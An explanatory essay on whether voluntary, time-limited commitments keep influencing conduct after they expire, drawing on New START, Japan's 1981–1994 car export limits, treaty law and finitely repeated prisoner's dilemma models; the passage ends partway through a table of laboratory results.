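# Whether voluntary, time-limited commitments still shape conduct after they expire

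## What ends when a commitment expires, and what can continue

States and companies often promise restraint for a fixed period, and some keep to it after the period ends. New START, a treaty that limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia, capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers, deployed or not, according to Chatham House's *The US and Russia's nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, as NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026) reported, and after that no treaty limited either arsenal.

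When New START expired, the legal limit on the US and Russian arsenals ended overnight, but the weapons were the same the next day. Any change in the arsenals would take much longer and might not happen at all. NPR reported that few experts expected an immediate build-up, and Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US* cited an estimate that each side could deploy hundreds more warheads within a couple of years. Whether the expired treaty still influences the two governments in the meantime is a harder question, and answering it requires some definitions.

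### Commitments and the ways they end

A commitment is a stated promise by a state or company about future conduct, whether or not it is legally binding. A political commitment is one that governments make to each other and deliberately choose not to make legally binding.

Some commitments have an end date, when they expire by their own terms. New START had a ten-year term from 2011 and allowed one five-year extension, which the parties agreed in 2021. Others have an end condition, an event that ends the commitment whenever it happens. The companies that made the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* of 2023 intended them to stand until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. A target date is the day by which a promised result is due. A company that pledges to halve its emissions by 2030 has set a target date, but the pledge may leave open what the company will do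 in 2031. A moratorium, a declared pause in an activity, is usually meant to be temporary, but it can have an end date, an end condition or neither.

A commitment lapses when it ends by its own terms and nobody renews or replaces it. A lapse differs from a withdrawal, in which one party leaves while the commitment is still in force. The law professor Laurence Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, cites a random sample of 142 treaties in which 60 percent had a clause allowing withdrawal, and he notes that in a two-party treaty one side's exit ends the agreement. A lapse also differs from a breach, which is a failure to do what a commitment requires while it still applies. Had New START been in full operation, a 1,551st deployed warhead would have been a breach on 4 February but not on 6 February, because the treaty had expired by then.

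Suspension pauses the obligations but leaves the agreement in existence. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023 and the United States followed, but the treaty still expired on schedule. Renewal continues the same commitment for another term, as the 2021 extension of New START did. Replacement substitutes a new agreement for the old one, as when New START replaced the 1991 treaty START I. Renewal and replacement can be hard to tell apart, and how they are classified affects any measure of how long agreements last. In her 2009 working paper *The Continent of International Law*, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos counts an extended agreement once and a renegotiated one as new, so two governments that cooperate for thirty years may appear in her data as one agreement or as five.

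### What the law releases and what it leaves

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement published by the British foreign ministry (FCDO, 1980), sets out how treaties end and what happens afterward. Under Article 54, a treaty can end in conformity with its own provisions, as it does when it reaches an end date, or at any time if all the parties consent. Under Article 70, termination "releases the parties from any obligation further to perform the treaty", but does not affect any right, obligation or legal situation that the parties created by carrying out the treaty before it ended.

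If a government buys surplus grain on credit under a three-year food agreement, the seller no longer has to ship grain when the agreement ends, but the buyer still owes for what it has received. Under Article 43 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state also keeps any duty in the treaty that it would have under international law anyway.

Article 70 applies unless the treaty provides otherwise or the parties agree otherwise, and negotiators sometimes extend obligations beyond termination. Helfer points to bilateral investment treaties that protect investments made before termination, but not later ones, for a further ten, fifteen or twenty years. An investor who has built a power station cannot move it when the treaty ends, so protection that stopped on the same day would be worth little.

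A ceiling on deployed warheads leaves much less behind. It creates no debt or property, and once Article 70 has released the parties, they owe each other almost nothing under the treaty. They may even owe each other less than they would under a suspension, because Article 72 requires states that have suspended a treaty to refrain from acts tending to obstruct its resumption. The Convention places no such duty on states whose treaty has expired. Reuters reported that Russia, in a statement hours before the expiry, assumed that the treaty no longer applied and that both sides were free to choose their next steps.

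None of these rules covers a political commitment or a company pledge. Articles 1 and 2 of the Convention confine it to treaties between states, and define a treaty as a written agreement governed by international law. This excludes promises that governments have deliberately kept out of law, and also company promises, because a company is not a state. The Convention therefore sets no default for how much notice a party to such a commitment must give before it stops, or for what it still owes for the period before. A treaty with no clause on its length or on withdrawal continues indefinitely, and Article 56 presumes that the parties may not withdraw from it. No such presumption applies when a company announces a safety practice without an end date, so the Convention doesn't settle whether the promise was permanent or could be dropped whenever the company chose.

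When a pledge that was never legally binding expires, the company's reasons for keeping it can still apply, including pressure from customers and staff, rivals doing the same, and fear of a law. But the company can now answer accusations that it broke its word by pointing to the end date. The more clearly the pledge stated that date, the stronger this answer is.

### Restraint, verification and expectations

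Three separate things can continue after a commitment expires. The first is the restraint itself, such as not deploying warheads or not selling a product. The second is verification, the inspections, data exchanges or audits that others use to check conduct. The third is what other parties expect, and therefore what they plan for. So it is usually too coarse to say only that an agreement "survived" or "collapsed".

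New START's inspections and data exchanges ended with the 2023 suspensions, three years before the treaty itself did. Under the treaty, inspectors visited missile, bomber and submarine bases, and each side told the other whenever it moved a nuclear weapon. Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists, in NPR's report, counted more than 25,000 of these notifications over the treaty's lifetime. After the suspensions, both governments continued to signal that they were keeping to the central limits, and in January 2026 Chatham House saw no evidence of large-scale breaches. The restraint therefore seems to have outlasted the means of checking it, although without inspections outsiders had to rely more on what each government said about itself.

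Expectations can hold or fail independently of the commitment itself. Chatham House thought that the weakened treaty still influenced behaviour because each side expected the other to comply. Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at the Primakov Institute in Moscow, told NPR that with neither limits nor negotiations both countries would "plan for the worst case scenario". If he is right, restraint could continue for a while after the expectation behind it has gone, with neither side adding a warhead this year but each ordering the equipment to do so later. Expectation could also outlast the treaty. Two days after the expiry, the podcast hosts Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Such a deal would have had no legal force and no inspections, and would have rested on expectation alone.

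A restraint may rest on reciprocity, with each side keeping to it on condition that the other does too. It can also last for quite different reasons. The party may have embedded it in contracts, staff, budgets or equipment, so that dropping it takes effort. For example, a firm that has written a pledge into its supplier contracts must renegotiate those contracts to get out of it, even if the pledge itself has expired.

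Or the limit may have been slack, set above what the party wanted to do anyway. There is some reason to suspect this of New START, at least on the Russian side. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, told NPR that the war in Ukraine had left Russia short of money and not particularly interested in building up its arsenal. Persistence means that conduct after the lapse differs from what it would have been had the parties never made the commitment, so an unchanged arsenal on 6 February, or even a year later, does not by itself show persistence. If a government stays under an old ceiling only because it cannot afford more missiles, the treaty is not the cause of its restraint.

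### Why negotiators choose end dates

Governments often set end dates on their promises to each other, even though this might seem to make the promises less believable. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2016) drew a random sample from the United Nations Treaty Series, the UN's published collection of registered agreements, and found that the typical agreement has a finite duration. More than 80 percent of the economic agreements set a termination date, as did just over half of the environmental ones. Since the legal default is an indefinite term, negotiators had to add these limits deliberately.

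In the sample Koremenos (2019) describes in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, 60 percent of the 234 agreements faced a high degree of what she calls uncertainty about the state of the world. Her coders applied that label where shocks could substantially alter how the gains were divided among the parties, or where there was great uncertainty about how the agreement would work in practice. In such conditions, a government that signs an open-ended agreement may get stuck with a bad deal, and the other parties know it will then be tempted to break its word. They have better grounds for believing a five-year promise, because the government can bear to keep it even if things go badly. On this argument, the end date makes the commitment more credible while it lasts.

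Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, treats the end date as insurance. Her model predicts that states use it more as uncertainty and their aversion to risk rise, and less as its cost rises. The predictions held up in a test on a random sample of agreements. In an earlier model, from *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001), the parties don't know at first how an agreement will divide the gains. They find out by living under it, and then renegotiate. The greater the initial uncertainty, the more they want a short term with a renegotiation at the end. A planned renegotiation is worth less when results vary for unrelated reasons, because the parties then learn little from a few years of experience. Investment treaties seem similar. Haftel and Thompson (2018), in *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?*, argue that states reopen them after learning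 more about the legal and political consequences of what they signed.

An end date can also help resolve a dispute. The 1962 International Coffee Agreement, one of Koremenos's main examples, gave each exporting country a quota in order to raise and stabilise prices. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while many African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted room to expand. All sides could accept a temporary division because the losers could try again later, whereas a permanent one would have been almost impossible to agree on. The parties changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, by which time Brazil's share of the total had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 percent. Bargaining over duration can be slow. According to the closing chapter of *The Continent of International Law*, states were still negotiating the duration clause of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty six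 years after talks began.

Uncertainty is probably not the only influence on how long states choose to make their agreements. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that the laws and institutions already in place when states negotiate also strongly influence that choice. Koremenos's figures come from the texts of agreements, so they cannot show how many states kept observing a limit after it expired.

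Still, the reason a commitment has a time limit should affect what the parties expect after it expires, as the coffee case suggests. For the exporters, the 1962 agreement was one round in a continuing bargain. They could expect quotas of some kind to follow, and a country that flooded the market between rounds would presumably have weakened its own position in the next one. The United States joined because it feared that collapsing coffee prices would ruin its Latin American neighbours during the Cold War, and Koremenos doubts that it would have accepted an indefinite duration. Once prices had recovered, those economies had diversified and the Cold War was over, it had no further use for a cartel, and nobody would expect it to keep supporting one. Koremenos counts that ending as a success and compares it to a patient who stops going to hospital because a broken limb has healed.

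New START is harder to interpret because the two governments treated its end date differently. The treaty had replaced an earlier one and its terms allowed no further formal extension, which suggested that a successor would follow. Putin's offer in autumn 2025 to keep the limits informally for one more year while negotiators worked is consistent with that reading, since the old limits could apply until a new treaty was agreed. President Trump called the treaty a badly negotiated deal and asked for a "new, improved, and modernized" one, and his administration wanted China in the talks. On that view, expiry was a way out of a bargain he disliked, and observing the limits afterwards would have prolonged it. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that six months later the two countries had neither a replacement nor a dialogue about one.

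## How to tell lasting influence from coincidence

Suppose two paint manufacturers each promise to keep their solvent emissions below 100 tonnes a year for five years. Neither renews its promise when it expires, and both emit 80 tonnes the following year. The first company bought a solvent-recovery unit to keep its promise, and would now emit 130 tonnes without it. The second was switching to water-based paint anyway because its customers preferred it, and would have emitted 80 tonnes without the promise. Their emissions records are identical, but only the first company behaves differently because of its old promise.

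Unchanged conduct after a commitment lapses has four possible explanations. The old commitment may still matter through the equipment, habits or expectations it left behind. It may never have constrained anyone, as with the second manufacturer. A party may have decided to drop the restraint but not yet managed to, because change is slow or costly. This is a common difficulty in judging nuclear forces. Or a new reason for the conduct may have replaced the old one. For example, if a law capping emissions at 80 tonnes takes effect in the month the promises expire, both companies will stay at 80 whatever they think of those promises.

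These explanations can overlap. If the first company would need a year to remove the recovery unit and rebuild its old production line, the delay exists only because of the promise, so it counts as lasting influence. A government that needs several years to build a submarine would need them even if it had never signed a treaty, so its delay is not evidence of the treaty's influence.

### The selection problem

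States choose which treaties to join, so the members of a treaty may differ from other states before it has had any effect on them. Political scientists call this a selection problem. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, raised it against what they called the managerial school, a group of scholars that included Abram and Antonia Chayes. The managerial school had found that states generally keep their treaties under little threat of punishment, and concluded that enforcement mattered less than many people supposed. Downs and colleagues accepted the finding but disputed the conclusion. Their argument runs as follows:

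1. Governments choose their treaties from an enormous number of possible ones.
2. They rarely spend much time and effort negotiating terms that they expect the parties to keep breaking.
3. Undemanding terms are easy to keep, because a party gains very little by cheating on them.
4. Most existing treaties therefore ask states to depart only modestly from what they would have done anyway.
5. So a high rate of compliance with existing treaties does not reveal how states would behave under demanding ones, or how much the treaties changed.

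Downs and colleagues compare the managerial school to a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She counts the mistakes at their concerts and finds about as many as in a district that made no cuts. But the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

Researchers have proposed measuring a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe that directly, so they suggest estimating it from the situation at signing or from the trend beforehand. By this measure, several famous agreements look shallow. The interim agreement from the US-Soviet SALT arms talks froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the number each side already had or was building. Most of the cuts in ozone-damaging chemicals associated with the Montreal Protocol came before states ratified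 it.

Deeper treaties need stronger punishment to deter cheating. In one worked example, two states start with tariffs of 100 percent. Two rounds of retaliation are enough to deter cheating on a treaty that cuts those tariffs by 5 percent, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut deeper than about 37 percent. By extension, states could keep to a shallow restraint for decades after its treaty expired with nothing enforcing it, while a deep restraint that lasted even a few years would need an explanation.

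Downs and colleagues concede that their argument fails if states seldom have much to gain by cheating, as the managerial school tends to assume. They also admit that some agreements look deep, such as the START treaty, which cut the delivery vehicles it covered by about 30 percent and warheads by 40 percent. They answer that those cuts are measured against the behaviour of a Soviet political system that no longer existed. This is a fair point about START, but it also exposes a weakness in their measure of depth, which depends on a guess about what states would have done without the treaty. A determined sceptic can usually find a guess that makes a treaty look shallow.

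A later dispute concerned Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, under which governments undertake not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions such as imports. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons concluded that accepting this obligation changed governments' behavior. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, re-examined the case and asked whether governments complied because of the commitment or because of the conditions that had led them to make it. Some of those conditions don't appear in any dataset, such as a finance minister's private determination to keep payments free. That determination might lead a government both to accept Article VIII and to comply with it, and a researcher who cannot observe it will attribute its effects to the treaty. In that case, the treaty screens for governments already willing to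 comply but does not constrain them.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain. They also objected that von Stein's statistical method relied on strong assumptions about how the unobserved factors were distributed, and argued that selection bias explained little of the gap between her estimate and the earlier one. The statistical dispute is hard to settle, since any correction for unobserved factors has to assume something about them. But Simmons and Hopkins are surely right that a treaty can do both. A government may accept Article VIII when it has no wish to restrict payments, then badly want to restrict them in a currency crisis three years later, when the obligation makes that harder.

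The dispute concerned commitments in force. Expired ones are even harder to judge, because members' conduct would stay the same whether the treaty had a lasting influence or had only selected members with their own reasons for restraint. A sudden change after expiry is more informative, because it suggests that the commitment had been restraining the party and no longer does.

### Tests for a single case

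Researchers usually have to judge a single case without knowing what the party would have done without the commitment. Several checks can narrow the possibilities, and the first is whether the limit actually constrained the party. Conduct that stops just short of the limit year after year suggests that it did. This can change with circumstances, so researchers need to check it for every year, not just at signing.

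How quickly the party could have exceeded the limit after it expired also matters. If a company has idle machines and waiting customers but still holds back for a year, slowness does not explain its restraint. If the party gives up sales or leaves capacity unused to stay below the limit, it would otherwise have exceeded it. This shows that the party has some reason for restraint, though that reason may be new.

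Governments and companies may cite an expired commitment because it sounds honourable, so the figures they keep to are better evidence of its influence than their explanations. A party that stops at exactly the old limit, when nothing else would lead it to that number, is probably still following the commitment. If it picks a new number, the old terms have lost at least some of their influence.

### A comparison with invented numbers

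When some companies sign a pledge and similar ones don't, researchers can use difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed over the same period. The figures here are invented and show average emissions per company in tonnes a year.

| | Before the pledge | During its term | After it lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 100 | 70 | 75 |
| Non-signatories | 110 | 100 | 90 |

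During the term the signatories cut their emissions by 30 tonnes. The non-signatories cut theirs by 10 without promising anything, perhaps because solvent had become more expensive. The estimated effect of the pledge is the difference between the two changes:

(70 − 100) − (100 − 110) = −20 tonnes

The same calculation for the period after the lapse gives a much smaller effect:

(75 − 100) − (90 − 110) = −5 tonnes

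Based on the comparison, the pledge accounts for 5 of the 25 tonnes by which the signatories are below their starting point. Those 5 tonnes are a quarter of its effect during the term. Someone who looked only at the signatories might credit the pledge with all 25 tonnes.

The method compares changes rather than levels, so it doesn't matter that the signatories were cleaner to begin with. But it assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the pledge. That assumption fails if companies sign because they are already planning cuts, which is a worry with any voluntary scheme, including the American 33/50 programme for reducing toxic releases. Figures from several years before the pledge can help reveal the problem, since groups that were already diverging would probably have continued to diverge.

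The non-signatories may also react to the pledge. If they copy the signatories, the estimated effect will be too small, and if they take over the polluting work that the signatories gave up, it will be too large. A new law that applies only to large companies could look like lasting influence if most of the signatories are large. For a treaty between two countries, there may be no comparable country outside it.

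### Japan's car export limits, 1981–1994

Japan limited its car exports to the United States from 1981 to 1994, and for nine of those years it did so without any request from Washington. The limits began under pressure, after the three largest American carmakers lost $4.2 billion between them in 1980 and Japan's share of the US market reached about 22 percent, according to Cohen in *The Route to Japan's Voluntary Export Restraints on Automobiles*. Senators proposed a law capping Japanese imports at 1.6 million cars a year. The Reagan administration professed to support free trade and didn't want to name a figure, so its trade representative, William Brock, went to Tokyo and indicated whether Japan's proposals would satisfy Congress. Japan settled on 1.68 million cars for the year from April 1981.

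According to *A review of Japanese voluntary export restraint (VER) on automobiles* (Atsumi, 2017), MITI, the Japanese trade ministry, announced that the export limits on cars would end by March 1984 whatever happened. The two governments then agreed on a fourth year at 1.85 million. On 1 March 1985 President Reagan declared that he would not urge Japan to extend the limits again (Reagan Library, 1985). Four weeks later MITI set a looser ceiling of 2.3 million on its own initiative. This replaced the lapsed arrangement with Washington, and Japan renewed it a year at a time.

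Atsumi's figures below are in thousands of cars. The ceilings cover April to March and the export figures cover January to December, so a small excess is not evidence of a breach.

| Year | Ceiling | Exports to the US | Built in the US by Japanese companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | none | 1,819 | – |
| 1981 | 1,680 | 1,761 | – |
| 1982 | 1,680 | 1,692 | 2 |
| 1983 | 1,680 | 1,698 | 55 |
| 1984 | 1,850 | 1,852 | 139 |
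| 1985 | 2,300 | 2,216 | 254 |
| 1986 | 2,300 | 2,348 | 509 |
| 1987 | 2,300 | 2,205 | 633 |
| 1988 | 2,300 | 2,051 | 794 |
| 1989 | 2,300 | 1,944 | 1,131 |
| 1990 | 2,300 | 1,876 | 1,320 |
| 1991 | 2,300 | 1,763 | 1,356 |
| 1992 | 1,650 | 1,584 | 1,417 |
| 1993 | 1,650 | 1,455 | 1,540 |
| 1994 | none from April | 1,442 | 1,787 |
| 1995 | none | 1,150 | 1,945 |

Exports stayed close to the ceiling throughout the first four years, but Nelson (1996), in *The Political Economy of U.S. Automobile Protection*, judges that the ceiling was not binding in the first two because the American car market was so depressed. A rough calculation supports him. If Japanese exports had risen and fallen with total US car sales after 1980, they would have been about 1.73 million in 1981 and 1.62 million in 1982, close to the ceiling in both years. By 1984 the market had recovered and the ceiling, then 1.85 million,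 had become a serious restriction, since the same calculation puts exports at 2.11 million.

When Washington stopped asking Japan to limit car exports in 1985, exports rose by 364,000 cars, or about 20 percent, within the year. Evidently, Japanese companies could expand quickly and the old ceiling had been holding them back. It is less clear how much the new ceiling held them back. American analysts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Japan's Trade Barriers Stir Congress to Anger* thought it would not reduce sales at all, but a MITI official told reporters that producers had wanted a larger increase and that no firm would be able to carry out its export plans in full.

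Exports close to 2.3 million in 1985 and 1986 suggest that MITI was right, at least for a short time. Aizcorbe (2007), in *Japanese exchange rates, export restraints, and auto prices in the 1980s*, tested whether the ceiling was binding by looking at car prices. If a ceiling is binding, scarcity sets the price of Japanese cars in America, and a stronger yen mostly reduces the exporters' profit. If it isn't, exporters pass the higher cost on to buyers, and American manufacturers can raise their prices too. Aizcorbe found that the yen had a significant effect on the prices of American-made cars after 1986, and concluded that the limits were no longer binding. Her results for earlier years were inconclusive, though consistent with a binding limit. Exports were 11 percent below the ceiling by 1988 and 23 percent below by 1991.

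While the limit was binding, the larger Japanese carmakers profited from it. They had fewer cars to sell than Americans wanted to buy, so they charged more for each one. A tariff would have raised revenue for the US government, but under an export limit the sellers kept the extra money. Robert Crandall, an economist whom Cohen cites, estimated that by mid-1984 Japanese cars cost 20 to 30 percent more than they otherwise would have, and that the limits added as much as $3 billion to Japanese companies' profits that year. If the companies had agreed among themselves to restrict supply, they would have risked prosecution under US antitrust law. An order from MITI reduced that risk.

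American carmakers raised their prices as well. Levinsohn, Berry and Pakes (1999), in *Voluntary Export Restraints on Automobiles*, estimated their extra profit at about $10 billion, with a standard error of about $7 billion, so the true figure could be far smaller. European exporters also charged more, so they cannot serve as an unaffected comparison group for the Japanese. The US International Trade Commission estimated the cost to car buyers at $15.7 billion over the first four years, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Japanese cars and US consumers*.

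Nelson finds it unsurprising that Japan was willing to continue the limits in 1985, given profits on this scale. Any single company would still have gained by shipping more cars while its rivals held back, which may explain the complaints MITI described. But scarcity profits disappear once a limit no longer restricts exports, so they cannot explain why Japan kept the ceiling until 1994.

Habit doesn't seem to be the explanation either. The Los Angeles Times' *MITI Official Says Japan to End Car Export Quotas* (1985) reports that in December 1985 an unnamed MITI official ruled out another extension without some exceptional justification. Two months later the minister extended the limit anyway, citing political and economic relations with the United States. The Los Angeles Times' *Japan Keeps Car Exports to U.S. at 2.3 Million* reports that later, when exports were well below the ceiling and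 Japan was considering a tenth straight year of limits, a senior official worried that Washington might take removing the ceiling as a challenge. Japanese officials were thinking about how Congress would react and don't seem to have been much concerned with the old terms.

Still, removing the ceiling could look like a challenge only because Japan had already imposed one. Without a history of limits, it is hard to imagine MITI setting one of 2.3 million when exports were below 2 million and falling. So the 1981 agreement probably had a lasting influence on what Japan announced, even though by then the announcement no longer reduced the number of cars it shipped.

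In March 1992 MITI cut the ceiling to 1.65 million, about 5 percent below that fiscal year's expected exports of 1.73 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japanese Car Export Quota to Be Reduced*. Officials hoped to prevent protectionist legislation. Exports had fallen by 6 percent in 1991 without any such cut, so this was a shallow concession in Downs and colleagues' sense. The limits ended in March 1994, after a new world trade agreement prohibited such limits, but exports did not surge and were 1 percent lower that year than the year before.

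By then Japanese companies were building more cars in the United States than they shipped there, and these factories may be the most durable result of the limits. Cars built in America did not count against the ceiling, which gave the companies another reason to build there while the ceiling was binding, and a factory doesn't close when an export limit ends. But Honda had set up its American manufacturing subsidiary in 1978, three years before the limits began. In the early 1980s the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required large foreign sellers to make most of their cars locally. The Senate never passed it, but Nelson thinks Japanese companies took it as a warning. The yen's sharp rise after 1985 then made exporting from Japan more expensive. Given these other reasons, some of the factories would almost certainly have been built without the export limits, but it is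 not known how many.

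## The argument that a known end date destroys cooperation

According to a game theory argument called backward induction, a promise of restraint with a fixed end date should fail long before that date, and perhaps never take hold. The reasoning starts from the last day and works back to the first. If the argument is right, an expired commitment would have no influence on later conduct, because nobody would have kept it while it was in force.

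### Unravelling from the last round

The usual setting is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose two governments have promised to limit their navies for ten years, with each year counting as one round. A government cooperates by keeping to the limit and defects by building beyond it. The table shows what a round is worth to a government, depending on what both sides do.

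| | Other side cooperates | Other side defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

The argument rests on four premises:

1. Both governments know which round is the last.
2. Nothing that happens after the last round depends on what they did before it.
3. Each cares only about its own total, and each is certain that the other reasons in the same way.
4. A single round played alone has only one stable outcome, which is mutual defection.

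In the tenth year, a government that defects gets 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defecting is better either way, and no later round remains in which the other could retaliate, so both defect. In the ninth year, each government knows that the other will defect in the tenth whatever happens now. The threat of retaliation therefore deters neither, and both defect again. The same reasoning applies to the eighth year and to each earlier year, back to the first. Each government ends up with 10 points over the decade instead of the 30 it would have had if both had cooperated every year.

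The argument implies that there is no restraint even on the first day, which is a much stronger claim than that restraint weakens as the end approaches. Yet governments routinely negotiate agreements with end dates, as Koremenos's sample shows, and they would hardly do so if they expected nobody to keep them. So at least one of the argument's premises must often be false.

### When there is no last round

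In an open-ended game, cooperation can survive if the players care enough about the future. Suppose each government cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. Each government's discount factor, δ, measures how much it cares about the future. It is the value today of one point received in the next round, so a government with a δ of 0.9 values that point at nine-tenths of a point now.

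If both sides keep cooperating, each expects

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

A government that defects gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good when 3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so

δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

*The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) points out that the discount factor can also include the chance of another round. If a government values next year at 0.95 of this year but sees only an 80 percent chance that the relationship will last that long, its effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, which still allows cooperation. At a 50 percent chance, the factor falls to 0.475, which is too low for cooperation.

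The same reasoning applies to a treaty with an end date. Let q be the probability that cooperation would continue past that date if neither side had defected before it. Defecting in the final year gains 2 points, but if cooperation would otherwise have continued, it costs 2 points in every later year. The expected loss is q(2δ + 2δ² + …), or 2qδ / (1 − δ). The final year is therefore safe if

q ≥ (1 − δ) / δ

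With a discount factor δ of 0.9, governments will cooperate in the last year if the chance q that cooperation continues afterwards is at least 11 percent. The minimum rises to 33 percent when δ is 0.75 and to 100 percent when δ is 0.5. If q is zero, governments defect in the last year, and cooperation starts to unravel from there. Cooperation is easier to sustain in earlier years, because a government that defects then has more to lose.

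Removing the end date doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Benoît and Krishna describe a game with no last round in which defecting against a cooperator pays 5, mutual cooperation pays 2 and mutual defection pays 0. The discount factor, which they also read as the chance of another round, starts high and declines towards one half. By the formula above, cooperation needs a factor of (5 − 2) / (5 − 0) = 0.6. The factor eventually falls below that level, and the players reason back from there to the first round, so nobody ever cooperates. If defecting against a cooperator pays 4 instead of 5, cooperation needs a factor of only 0.5, and it can last because the factor never falls that low. An open-ended promise between parties who expect to deal with each other less over time may therefore be more fragile than a five-year promise between parties who expect to keep dealing with each other.

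### Which premises hold

The premise that nothing after the last round depends on earlier conduct is false for most treaties. After a treaty ends, the two governments still trade, negotiate and watch each other, just as two AI developers would still be competitors after a joint pledge expired.

The repeated-game formula depends on q, the chance that cooperation continues, which is lower than the chance that the two sides stay in contact. Even in a game that never ends, permanent mutual defection is also stable, because neither side gains by cooperating alone. If both governments expect the other to start building on the day of expiry, they have no reason to hold back. An end date can do harm by giving both sides the same day on which to expect defection. Meeting the formula's condition makes restraint after expiry possible but does not guarantee it.

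Many real relationships also violate the premise that a single round has only one stable outcome. Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved that under weak conditions a sufficiently long game with a known end can sustain almost any average result that gives each player at least what that player could guarantee alone. The main condition is that each player does better in one stable outcome of the single round than in another. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma doesn't meet this condition, but a small addition to the game is enough to meet it.

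Suppose the two governments can also impose sanctions. If both do, each gets −2. If only one does, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. The tenth and final year now has two stable outcomes, mutual defection at 1 each and mutual sanctions at −2 each. The governments can therefore agree to cooperate in the ninth year, then defect in the tenth if both cooperated or impose sanctions if either cheated. A government that cheats in the ninth year gains 2 points then but loses 3 in the tenth, so if they discount the future only slightly, neither cheats, and cooperation fails only in the final year.

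This arrangement is weak because sanctions hurt both sides. In the tenth year, two governments facing −2 each could agree to overlook the offence and take 1 each instead. If they foresee this in the ninth year, the threat no longer deters them. Benoit and Krishna (1993), in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, found that the long-run outcomes that survive such renegotiation either converge to a single outcome or are all efficient, depending on the game. A punishment that only the cheater suffers, such as exclusion from the next agreement, would be more credible.

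The argument also assumes that each side is certain how the other reasons, which is just as doubtful. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) tries to explain why people in experiments cooperated for long stretches when the theory ruled it out. It assumes that one player thinks there is a small chance that the other can only play tit-for-tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. Cooperating with a tit-for-tat player is worthwhile, so a calculating player has reason to imitate one. The first time it defects against a cooperator, it reveals that it is not playing tit-for-tat, and both sides defect from then on.

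Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit, which depends on the payoffs and the size of the doubt and doesn't grow with the length of the game. With the naval payoffs above and a 10 percent chance that the other side plays tit-for-tat, their formula guarantees that a calculating player will imitate tit-for-tat while more than 62 rounds remain. A ten-year treaty with one round a year is too short for that guarantee to apply. But if each side can observe the other and respond every month, ten years contain 120 rounds, which is one reason frequent inspections and data exchanges might matter. Cooperation can also last longer than the formula guarantees. In one of their examples, Kreps and colleagues expected defection only in the final round.

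Even a slight doubt can sustain cooperation. The first player may know that the second is not a tit-for-tat player, but if the second isn't sure the first knows this, it will keep acting like one, and the first will pretend to believe it because both benefit. When the players are unsure only whether the other enjoys mutual cooperation, however, Kreps and colleagues found that both must have this doubt, and even then cooperation is possible but not assured.

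The last round may also be less certain than the treaty text suggests, because the parties may extend the treaty or end it early. Until the 2021 extension of New START, for example, neither government could be sure what year the treaty would end. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from shared certainty about the number of rounds is enough to allow cooperation.

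### What people do in the laboratory

These results show that cooperation can be rational under an end date. For a long time, experiments on whether people actually cooperate seemed to conflict. In some, players defected earlier as they gained experience, as backward induction implies, and in others they defected later. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2018) reanalyses five earlier experiments with 340 participants and reports a larger new one.

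The participants were undergraduates at New York University. Each student played a prisoner's dilemma for a fixed number of rounds with one partner, then started again with another partner chosen at random, for 20 or 30 games in all. Students knew from the instructions how many rounds each game had, which was four for some students and eight for others. Mutual cooperation earned each player 51 points per round, and mutual defection earned each 39. With the hard payoffs, a player who defected against a cooperator got 87 points and the cooperator got 5. With the easy payoffs, the defector got 63 and the cooperator got 22.

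Embrey and colleagues also calculated how confident a player must be in a partner before it makes sense to cooperate at all. They compared two simple strategies, always defecting and cooperating until someone defects. If the payoffs are rescaled so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0, with *g* as the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator, *l* as the loss from cooperating with a defector and *H* as the number of rounds, the required confidence is

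*l* / (*H* − 1 + *l* − *g*)

The required confidence falls as the number of rounds increases, because the player can gain from cooperating in more rounds but still risks being cheated only once. The table shows this confidence, calculated from the payoffs, and the percentage of choices that were cooperative.

| Payoffs and length | Confidence required | First round, games 1–15 | First round, games 16–30 | Last round, games 1–15 | Last round, games 16–30 |
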